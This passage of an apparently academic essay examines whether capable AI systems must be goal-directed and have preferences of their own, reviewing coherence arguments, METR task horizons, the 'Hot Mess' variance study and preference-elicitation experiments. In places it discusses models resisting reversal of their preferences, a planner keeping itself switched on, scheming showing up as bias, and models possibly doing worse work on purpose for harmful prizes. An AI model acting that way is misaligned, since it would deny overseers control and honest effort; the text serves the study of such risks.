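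Goldstein and Levinstein call for experiments on how a model's strategies change with the wording of its prompts. Researchers could combine these experiments with the test by Ward and colleagues. They would give an agent the same task in hundreds of wordings, guarantee one outcome at a time, and record when the agent stops working towards that outcome. If the agent's underlying goal is to please the user, it should give up almost any other aim once the user is certain to be pleased anyway.

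## Whether intelligence requires goal-directed behaviour

An AI system could act with intentions for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. Premise 1 is that intelligence and intentions are connected, and people defend it in different ways. Some define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Others argue that an intelligent agent would make its choices consistent to avoid needless losses, and that consistent choices amount to pursuing a goal. A more practical argument is that customers pay for systems that can finish long tasks, and that training a system to do this makes it goal-directed.

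### Intelligence as success at goals

After comparing definitions by psychologists and others, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, settled on the view that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

π is the agent's policy. An environment μ responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. In words, an agent's intelligence is the reward it can expect in each environment, added up over all environments, with simple environments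 counting for more.

Suppose there were only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist that earns 1 in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one scores about 0.03, while a mediocre generalist that earns 0.5 in both scores about 0.08. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

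Nobody can calculate the true score, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter justify giving simpler environments more weight by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects this justification for the weights.

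For premise 1, the rewards matter more than the weights. Defining intelligence as success at achieving goals doesn't imply that an intelligent system has goals of its own. Whoever designs the test chooses the environments, and the environments determine what earns a reward. An agent with a high score goes left or right depending on which is rewarded. This shows that it can achieve many different goals that somebody else has set. Legg and Hutter do describe the agent as having a fixed goal of its own, to maximise reward, but their formula doesn't test for this. They place no limits on how the agent works inside, so an enormous table listing an action for every possible history would score as well as a planner that took the same actions.

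Anything that reliably collects rewards in so many settings is plastic and persistent, and therefore goal-directed, but only in a sense that also applies to a thermostat. Legg and Hutter also allow that an agent could be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective to apply its intelligence to. They set this case aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure intelligence, but their definition then assumes an objective, so it can't show that being intelligent involves having one. The definition also leaves out good judgement about which goals are worth having, which some people count as part of intelligence.

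### Paying to go round in a circle

The coherence argument starts with an agent whose preferences form a circle. The agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap any item for one it prefers. It has A and 10 in cash, and a trader makes it a series of offers.

| Offer | What the agent then holds | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 10 |
| C in exchange for A and 1 | C | 9 |
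| B in exchange for C and 1 | B | 8 |
| A in exchange for B and 1 | A | 7 |

The agent accepts each offer because it prefers the new item to the one it has. It ends up with the item it started with and 3 less in cash, and after two more rounds it will have only 1 left. Philosophers call this a money pump. It couldn't happen to an agent that gave each item a fixed number and paid only to trade for an item with a higher number.

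Yudkowsky presents the coherence argument to AI researchers in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He points out that expected utility's popularity among academics is no reason for an AI to use it. The better reason, in this argument, is that an agent that does anything else will lose things it cares about. An advanced AI would avoid such losses, so it would act as if it were maximising expected utility. The conclusion is that it would be goal-directed.

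Rohin Shah objected to this last step. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises the objection, any behaviour whatsoever maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The trick is to let the function score whole histories. Take any system that always responds to the same history in the same way, and define

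u(h) = 1 if every action in the history h is the one this system would take at that point, and u(h) = 0 otherwise

Whatever the system does, its history scores 1, and no other behaviour could score higher. A robot that only twitches maximises its own function of this kind. So does the agent in the table, because its function assigns 1 to the history in which it pays three fees to get A back.

An agent can also care about histories. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Grace imagines an airline telling a customer that it has money-pumped them. The customer paid to fly out and back and is now where they started with less money, but they aren't worried, because they wanted the trip.

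*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore the connection is to restrict what the utility function can score. If it can score only the items and the cash, the agent in the table isn't maximising any such function. Maximum entropy goal-directedness avoids trivial results in a similar way, by having the researcher choose the outcomes first. But we then need an independent reason to expect an intelligent system to care about outcomes of that sort, and the coherence argument doesn't supply one.

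### What the theorems prove

People who make the coherence argument often cite "coherence theorems". These are supposed to prove that an agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves this. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that an agent's preferences fit an expected utility function if they satisfy certain conditions. It doesn't prove that anything bad will happen to an agent that violates those conditions.

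One of the conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Many people's preferences are incomplete. Someone might be unable to rank a job in Paris against a very different job in London, and might still be unable to rank them if the Paris job came with a small bonus. This person isn't indifferent between the two original jobs, because if they were, the bonus would make them prefer the Paris job.

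Such a person might swap the Paris job with the bonus for the London job, because they don't prefer either, and then swap the London job for the Paris job without the bonus, for the same reason. They would then be worse off than when they started. They can avoid this by never taking an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, they stay in London. Their preferences are still incomplete, so no utility function represents those preferences, but nobody can exploit the person in this way.

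Some defenders of coherence arguments reply that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too narrow. By the term they mean only a result showing that an agent must be consistent in a certain way to avoid a certain kind of self-defeat. That claim is reasonable for the circular trader. But to show that an agent must maximise expected utility, they would need an equally good case for every condition, including completeness.

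Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, concludes that the argument fails, but that we can learn something from its failure about how to model advanced AI. Harris's *Summary* of the paper lists three claims that must hold for us to predict an AI's behaviour this way: the AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and we can predict what an expected utility maximiser does.

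All of these claims are open to doubt. An agent with circular preferences loses out only if somebody offers it the right series of trades, and it could simply stop trading once it noticed the circle. This may take less computation than checking that all its preferences are consistent, which matters if computing power is limited. Thornley's rule lets an agent avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility. Shah's construction shows that knowing an agent maximises some utility function doesn't help us predict its behaviour unless we also know something about the function.

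### Coherence as a pressure

Grace agrees that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directedness but argues that it pushes systems in that direction. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes the effect as a "non-zero pressure" on advanced AI to become more coherent, and arguably more goal-directed, provided it is already at least minimally goal-directed.

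For example, suppose the circular trader cares about its cash as well as the items, and can examine and change its own preferences. Once it sees that it has paid 3 for nothing, it has a reason to drop one of the preferences that caused the loss. Its developers may have the same reason to retrain it.

This claim is more plausible than the original, but weaker. The pressure acts only on a system that already has goals, so it could strengthen them but not create them. It also doesn't determine which goals the system ends up with. The trader will rank A first and C last if it drops its preference for C over A, or B first and A last if it drops its preference for A over B, and both rankings are coherent. Nobody has measured the pressure, so it could be too weak to matter compared with the effects of training.

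### Long tasks and paying users

Developers may build goal-directed systems even if intelligence doesn't require them to. Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database. Halfway through, a conversion fails and the manual is wrong. An agent that only follows a list of steps will stop, but an agent that keeps track of what it is trying to achieve can look for another way to finish. If developers reward agents for finishing jobs, training will favour whatever makes them keep going in situations like this.

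METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which this chance falls to 50 per cent. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that would take an expert 12 hours, however long the agent itself works on them.

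These horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. METR updated its measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of such tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would mean about a tenfold increase in a year.

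The exact time horizons are uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that were long enough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Faisal also reports that the models still do worse than people on open-ended work that calls for judgement and has no answer to check.

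Even with these uncertainties, the trend is good evidence for a behavioural version of premise 1. To finish a week's work, an agent has to notice when a step fails, try something else, and stop working on a subtask once it is done. It would therefore often pass Ward and colleagues' behavioural test for intention. But the user chose the task, and the agent may have no aim that outlasts it. The evidence also comes from systems that developers trained for such work, so we can't infer from it whether an equally intelligent system trained differently would act the same way.

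### Predictors, question answerers and characters

Some systems are very capable at a task without seeming to pursue a goal. For example, a base model that is good at predicting chess moves might continue a game between masters with a strong move and a game between beginners with a weak one, because it isn't trying to win both games.

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues describe language models before reinforcement learning as dynamical systems rather than optimisers. A model's state changes from step to step as it writes, but the changes don't aim at anything until further training makes the model act like an optimiser. They add that systems optimising a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small share of all possible dynamical systems. In a later online discussion, one of the researchers agreed that systems with almost any interesting property a developer might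 want are just as rare. The rarity of optimisers shows that producing one takes effort, and developers are already putting in a great deal of it.

A question answerer could be more impressive than a predictor and still not intend to affect the world. A machine could receive a mathematical question, search for a proof, print it and stop. It would print the same proof if the user already knew it, so by Ward and colleagues' test it isn't acting in order to inform anyone. Arguably it still intends to find a proof, since it would stop searching if it had one. But if its model covers only the steps of a proof, as AlphaGo's covers only the board, it can't form plans about its users or its power supply. This description is coherent even if the proofs are brilliant.

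A good question answerer would be easy to turn into an agent. The scaffolding would only have to ask it which command to run next, run that command, report the result and ask again. The combined system would pursue whatever goal the user had put in the question, so a model's lack of goals of its own is little protection once people want an agent.

Language models can also play characters. The same model can write the parts of a devoted nurse and a poisoner without necessarily wanting what either wants, just as an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland. Unlike an actor on stage, however, a model with access to tools can carry out what its character decides. Developers also train their chatbots to play one character, the helpful assistant, nearly all the time. The more consistently a model plays this character, the less the character's goals differ in practice from the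 model's own.

Some evidence suggests that models have preferences of their own when nobody gives them a goal. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose one task from each pair and start on it. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Their favourites were nearly always questions that the researchers had designed to elicit the kind of text models write when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues think that training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. But preferring one task to another is very different from planning to change the world so that the preferred task comes up more often.

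### More capable models make more consistent choices

If there is pressure towards coherence, more capable models should have fewer circular preferences. Two of the eight possible sets of pairwise choices among three options are circular, so a model that chose at random would have circular preferences a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred and found that the probability of circular preferences fell sharply as models got larger, to below 1 per cent in the largest. A utility function also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Wang and colleagues found a similar trend in experiments where the models had to act on their choices.

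*Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test of coherence, and that a model with coherent values should also handle new cases sensibly. The paper tested models on "ladders" of statements, each describing a stronger version of the same thing, and compared every step with 30 other statements. A coherent model should choose higher steps more often than lower ones. The models were less coherent by this test than earlier work had suggested, and whether they reasoned before answering seemed to matter more than their size.

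Avoiding circular preferences is also easy. A model that always picked the option with the longer description would manage it, but that wouldn't show it had values. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position in the question, and had to correct for this. The trend suggests that capable models rank options more consistently, but it doesn't show that they are trying to bring about the options they rank highly.

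### Are capable systems a hot mess?

The usual assumption in arguments about dangerous AI is that a very intelligent system would pursue its goal single-mindedly. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this because humans, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, are "total hot messes" who keep undermining their own plans. He hypothesised instead that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent.

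To test this hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists, most of whom had worked in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known people, and institutions. Five participants ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single, consistent set of goals. None of them knew the hypothesis. The participants judged the more intelligent entities to be less coherent among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models.

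Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study and points out several problems. The participants agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence, so they may have understood "coherence" differently. They may also have mistaken complicated goals for incoherence. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so because we understand less of what it does. A less coherent agent can also be more effective. In an invented example, an agent's ability rises from 10 to 40 while the share it uses coherently falls from 80 to 50 per cent, so its effective ability rises from 8 to 20.

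The 2026 study by Hägele and colleagues, of whom Sohl-Dickstein is one, replaces these judgements with measurements of how AI models fail. It divides errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the coffee robot has to put a cup in the centre of the desk.

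| Where the cup lands | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 cm to the left | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 cm or 5 cm to the left, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 3 cm to the left or right, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

A robot that always puts a cup 3 cm to the left of where it should go behaves as though it had the wrong target, whereas one that misses on both sides seems to have the right target but imprecise movements.

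The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, generally with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much more scattered, so the pattern was not just due to harder questions taking longer. Sonnet 4 changed its answer to one question about being disconnected on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because its variance was unusually high.

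Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, while their errors on the hardest questions became more scattered, though this second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell faster with size. The networks seem to have learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Averaging several answers reduces variance, but an agent usually can't average actions in the real world, because it can't undo the first one and try again.

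*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a large share of variance is not reassuring by itself. A model with a bias of one in a million and a variance of one in a thousand would count as highly incoherent, even though it rarely errs. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Another defended the study, arguing that AI companies work to reduce their models' errors overall, not to change how the errors divide into bias and variance. If a model did scheme, its errors would show up as bias.

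That is true only if the test includes situations in which scheming would make a difference. Most of the tasks in the study have a known right answer, and the researchers believe that the models' training objectives fitted these tasks well. They say they would worry more about cases in which the objective is wrong. In those cases, as models become more capable, other errors might shrink towards zero, leaving the mistaken objective as the main source of error. People who worry about misaligned goals have a very similar scenario in mind.

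Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that it would be a warning sign if intelligence and coherence began to rise together. They already do when coherence is measured by circular preferences, which are less common in more capable models. But how scattered a model's errors are shows no consistent trend with model size, and errors become more scattered on longer tasks. These results are compatible because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still be unreliable at bringing them about. Neither contradicts METR's measurements, which cover how often agents succeed but not how they fail. An agent could complete half of all week-long tasks and fail at the rest in a different way each time.

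Some commentators on the study go further and argue that, at least for solving new problems, intelligence can't be separated from this sort of coherence. One of them grants that developers could improve a system at everything except breaking new problems down into familiar ones. Such a system might do most tasks better than most people, but it could not carry out a long project of a new kind. The commenter adds that developers are trying to build systems that can carry out such projects.

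### Which reading of premise 1 survives

On this evidence, the strong reading of premise 1 fails. Legg and Hutter's definition assumes a goal without showing that the system has one, the coherence argument at most puts pressure on systems that already have preferences, and the proof machine is a coherent example of intelligence without intentions towards the world. The middle reading holds if intention is defined by behaviour, because developers are training systems for long tasks and those systems increasingly succeed. This is due more to the training than to intelligence itself, and a company that trained only question answerers might get equally intelligent systems to which the middle reading did not apply. There is much less evidence that systems have lasting aims they would carry from one user's task to the next, and premise 1 needs such aims only if the danger is supposed to come from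 goals that nobody gave the system.

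## From intentions to preferences that count as standards

An agent that works for a week to finish a task acts with intentions, at least in the behavioural sense. Premise 2 is that such an agent also has preferences that count as standards for it, so that its own choices can fall short of them. People clearly have preferences like this. It is disputed whether every agent with intentions also has them, and experiments on language models suggest that a system can rank outcomes very consistently without doing much to bring about the ones it ranks highly.

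### The smoker's two rankings

A smoker wants to quit but lights another cigarette. She reveals a preference for smoking over not smoking, which is called her revealed preference. Her normative preference is the opposite ranking, the one she should have by her own standard.

The distinction is common in behavioural economics. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines normative preferences as those that represent a person's actual interests. Economists usually assume that people's choices reveal these interests, and sometimes they are right. If a child picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, nobody has grounds to overrule her. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's shares may misunderstand the risk, since surveys find that workers on average consider such shares safer than a diversified fund.

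Choices can also depend on things that have little to do with anyone's interests. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed the default for their pension plans. When employees had to sign up, 25 to 43 per cent had joined six months after starting work. When the company enrolled them unless they objected, 86 to 96 per cent were in the plan. Laibson (2010) gives similar figures for a typical firm, where 40 per cent of employees participate if they have to opt in, 70 per cent if they have to make a choice, and 90 per cent if they are enrolled unless they opt out. He then asks which of these is the normative preference, a question we can't settle from the participation rates.

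The smoker's problem is one of timing, and a calculation from Beshears and colleagues fits it well. Suppose quitting costs her 4 units of discomfort at the time and brings 6 units of better health later. She gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. When she thinks about quitting next week, both the cost and the benefit are in the future:

−½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = 1

She therefore plans to quit. When next week arrives, the cost is in the present:

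−4 + ½ × 6 = −1

She therefore smokes, and plans to quit the week after. She has two revealed preferences, one for plans and one for actions, and nothing in her behaviour determines which should count. Beshears and colleagues discuss several ways to find out. In one, an economist estimates how people choose, including their biases, and then applies axioms, supplied by the economist rather than the data, about which of the estimated preferences deserve respect.

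The same problem affects anyone who tries to infer an AI system's standards from its behaviour. Someone who sees only that a person smokes can't tell whether that person is happy to smoke or is trying to quit and failing. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showing that even favouring simpler explanations can't rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

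Premise 2 requires a standard that belongs to the agent, which the economists' definition doesn't quite capture. Quitting may be in the interests of a smoker who has no wish to quit, but he doesn't fail by his own standard when he smokes. It is also doubtful that a coffee robot has any interests. Philosophers disagree about whether intending something is enough to give an agent a standard of its own.

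### Wanting without approving

David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. A person who believes a café is open will not go there unless they also want something from it. Hume also thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. Modern Humeans conclude that an action needs only a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that the person need not judge the thing they desire to be worth having.

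The main argument for this view is that desires and beliefs seem to explain actions completely. The smoker's craving for nicotine and her belief that a cigarette will relieve it explain why she lit one. She also disapproves of smoking, but the explanation works without that fact.

Many machines meet these conditions. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini discuss an agent in Smallville whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what they would like to do there, and included their suggestions in its plans. According to the action-based theory of desire, it desired a successful party, whether or not it was conscious.

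If nobody had come, the desire would have gone unsatisfied, but that is not the same as failing to meet a standard. Humeans can accept a modest standard about means, by which an agent that wants a party and knowingly does nothing to bring one about has made some kind of mistake. But they have no similar standard for the goal itself, unless the agent has other desires that conflict with it.

Warren Quinn illustrates this difficulty with a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear music or news, or to avoid silence. His disposition explains what he does, but it doesn't seem to give him a reason to do it. The smoker's craving raises a similar problem. If she has most reason to do whatever she most strongly desires, she was right to light up. Some Humeans avoid this result by appealing to what she would want if she were calm and well informed. That gives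 her a standard, but it comes from an idealised version of her and not from the desire that moved her.

The Humean view implies that a machine that plans well but endorses nothing has real desires and intentions. It can be mistaken about means, but it has no standard for its ends, so premise 2 is at best true of it in a weak sense.

### Seeing some good in it

An older view, known as the guise of the good, is that people pursue only what they see as good in some way. It goes back to Aristotle and Aquinas. Anscombe defended a version of it with the example of someone who says they want a saucer of mud. If they can't say what is desirable about having it, and reject every suggestion, it is hard to understand them as wanting the mud at all. On this view, the answer to "Why are you doing that?" explains an action by showing what the agent saw as good about it.

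The smoker is less of a problem for this view than she first appears. She doesn't think smoking is best, but she sees some good in it, namely relief. People who do wrong for its own sake are harder to explain. In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls stealing pears with his friends as a boy. They threw most of the pears to the pigs, and he writes that he loved the wrongdoing itself. One reply is that he must still have seen some good in it, such as the pleasure of defying a rule. Augustine adds that he would not have done it alone, so the company may have been part of the attraction. But the same kind of reply could be given to any example, and then the thesis would rule nothing out. Animals and small children are another difficulty, because they seem to act with aims without being able to judge anything to be good.

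The consequences for a machine depend on what counts as seeing something as good. A chess program gives each position a number and moves towards the higher ones. If that is enough, any planner sees its goals as good, and premise 2 is easily satisfied. But the program may use the number only to select a move, without representing the move as worth making. If seeing something as good requires more than scoring options, a planner that lacks the further element has no intentions, and the objection applies to premise 1.

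A person can also be wrong to see good in something. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, so it would be risky to build an AI that carries out whatever its user intends. The guise of the good implies that an agent has a standard, but that standard may be a bad one.

### The addict and the wanton

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other creatures in having desires about their desires. He compared two addicts with the same craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, and when he takes the drug he feels that a force other than his own will has moved him. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. Only the unwilling addict, like the smoker who wants to quit, fails by his own standard.

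Frankfurt also described a third kind of addict, the wanton, who has desires but doesn't care which of them moves him to act. Frankfurt stressed that a wanton can still reason very well about how to get what he wants. This description almost exactly fits a machine that plans well and endorses nothing. If Frankfurt is right that such a creature is possible, the strong reading of premise 2 is false.

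Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is just one more desire. If the smoker's craving has no authority over her, it is unclear why her wish to be free of the craving should have any. She might also wish that she cared less about her health, which would create another conflict one level up. Frankfurt later replied that this series of desires can end when a person is wholehearted, meaning satisfied with a desire and with no wish to change it. But a person could be wholehearted because of brainwashing, or because they have never thought about the desire.

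*Utility Engineering* offers some evidence about what language models prefer regarding their own preferences. Researchers took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked and asked how it ranked a future in which its preference between them had reversed. The larger the model, the more its choices went against reversing a strong preference. This resembles Frankfurt's endorsement, but there is a simpler explanation. An agent that only wants coffee has a reason to avoid becoming one that wants tea, because it would then fetch less coffee. It needs no view about whether wanting coffee is good. The models were also only answering questions, and the researchers say their results don't indicate that current models actively resist such changes.

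### Holding oneself to a principle

Christine Korsgaard thinks that agency itself requires standards. Suppose a woman decides to write a book, but gives up every time she feels tired, bored or afraid. If giving up never counted as a failure, there would be no difference between deciding to write the book and merely feeling like it now and then. Korsgaard argues that to will something, a person must commit to taking the necessary means even when they have conflicting desires. If a person did whatever their strongest desire pushed them to do, the desire would produce the movement and the person would not be acting. They act only if they follow a principle they would also apply on other occasions.

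The smoker is an obvious counterexample, because she breaks her own principle but lights the cigarette on purpose, and it would be odd to deny that this is an action. Korsgaard replies that a thing can fail to meet a standard that is part of what it is. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house, but still a house. Similarly, the smoker still acts, but her action is defective as an action.

David Enoch raised a different objection. He imagined a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aims or commitments that are supposed to make something an agent. If Korsgaard says that a creature must hold itself to principles to be an agent, the creature can reply that it is content to be a shmagent. Korsgaard's defenders answer that a person can't step outside agency to ask whether to be an agent, because asking and deciding are already things agents do.

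That answer may work for people, but it is little reassurance about machines. A planner without principles never has to ask whether to be an agent. By Korsgaard's definition it doesn't act, so it has no intentions in the relevant sense, but it can still search for plans that keep it switched on and carry out the best one.

The four views therefore lead to different verdicts on the same machine, one that plans well but endorses nothing.

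| View | Does the machine have intentions? | Do intentions bring standards with them? |
|---|---|---|
| Humean | Yes | Only about means |
| Guise of the good | Only if ranking outcomes counts as seeing good in them | Yes |
| Frankfurt | Yes | Only if the agent endorses some of its desires |
| Korsgaard | No | Yes |

The views that support premise 2 do so by requiring more of an intention, which makes premise 1 harder to establish. Agents' ability to finish long tasks is evidence that they have intentions in the Humean sense, but nobody has shown that it is evidence of intentions in Korsgaard's sense. An argument that uses the weaker sense in premise 1 and the stronger sense in premise 2 is invalid.

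### What forced choices measure

Experiments can test whether a model has preferences in a given sense, though they can't settle what an intention is. In the best-known study, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, answering "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

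They then fitted a utility to every outcome. A model's choices vary, so each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If x's average utility is 1 higher than the other option's and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Simple probes could predict these utilities from the models' internal activity.

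Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny this preference if asked directly. They also asked the models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

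Mazeika and colleagues say their main method elicits stated preferences, which is an important limit. Nothing happens to the painting or to anyone's life when a model writes "A", so the experiment can show that a model ranks the options consistently, but not that the ranking motivates it or is a standard for it.

Forcing a model to choose may also create a preference where there was none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. The researchers compared each model's ranking of the values with its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The rankings matched the choices much better when neutral answers were allowed for the abstract questions only than when they weren't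 allowed at all. For one large Llama model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, presumably because the weak preferences had dropped out. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, many models used them so often that the correlation fell to around zero or below.

Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own ranking of the 16 values as an instruction and presented the dilemmas again. If a person holds a value as a standard, a reminder of it should bring their choices closer to it. But after the reminder, many of the models, including all the Claude models, made choices that matched their rankings less closely. This is only weak evidence that the rankings were not standards, because instructions that list many values steer models poorly anyway.

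### Offering a model what it prefers

A preference that motivates an agent should affect how hard it works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between outcomes in four categories. One category was policies, and the other three were lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries, and animals of different species. In each category, the models' choices fitted a consistent ranking, which predicted at least 89 per cent of the choices that the researchers had not used to fit it.

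Next, they told the models that they were entering a competition. For example, a model had to write an essay on whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and if it won, a sponsor would fund a project to save 60 giant pandas. In half the cases the prize came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other half from the bottom third. The other tasks were to summarize grant proposals, report on technical incidents, and translate from Chinese. A panel of three language models, which didn't know about the prizes, compared 8,400 pairs of entries.

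Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompt in other ways to make sure that the models could do better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea to make the greatest effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
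| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

If a change makes no difference, each version should win half the time. The preferred prizes did not reliably improve the work of any model on any task. The plea for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, while a preferred prize added fewer than two.

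The researchers checked several other explanations. The size of the gap between the two prizes made no consistent difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no prize. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't help. The plea for effort improved their work, so they were not already doing their best. A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online account of the study, suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that the harmful prizes appeared in the same prompts and had an effect, and that the models rarely expressed this suspicion in their written reasoning.

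The harmful prizes included research into biological weapons that target particular ethnic groups. Even after the researchers removed outright refusals, the models' work for these prizes was worse than usual. The models might have been trying to lose so that the research wouldn't be funded, or training may have made them write worse whenever a prompt contains something harmful. Ward and colleagues' test for intention could separate these explanations. If the sponsor were going to fund the weapons research whoever won, a model that was trying to prevent it would have no reason to write badly, but a trained reaction would probably persist.

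Under the action-based theory, the study is evidence that the rankings from forced choices are not desires, or are too weak to matter in these tasks, but not that the models have no desires at all. Zhou and Ackerman did not compare the models with people, who also might not write a better essay about bike lanes for the sake of 60 pandas, and they did not test the most advanced models.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that models' stated preferences affect some kinds of behaviour. Five models ranked 72 potential recipients of donations. When a simulated user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' advice followed their rankings almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. They also refused more often to give advice when they ranked the recipients low. But when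 a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one tended to do worse, and two showed no difference. In the clearest case, accuracy rose only from 88.9 to 89.5 per cent. Preferences had no significant effect on longer tasks that required tools, though the researchers ran too few trials to detect a small one.

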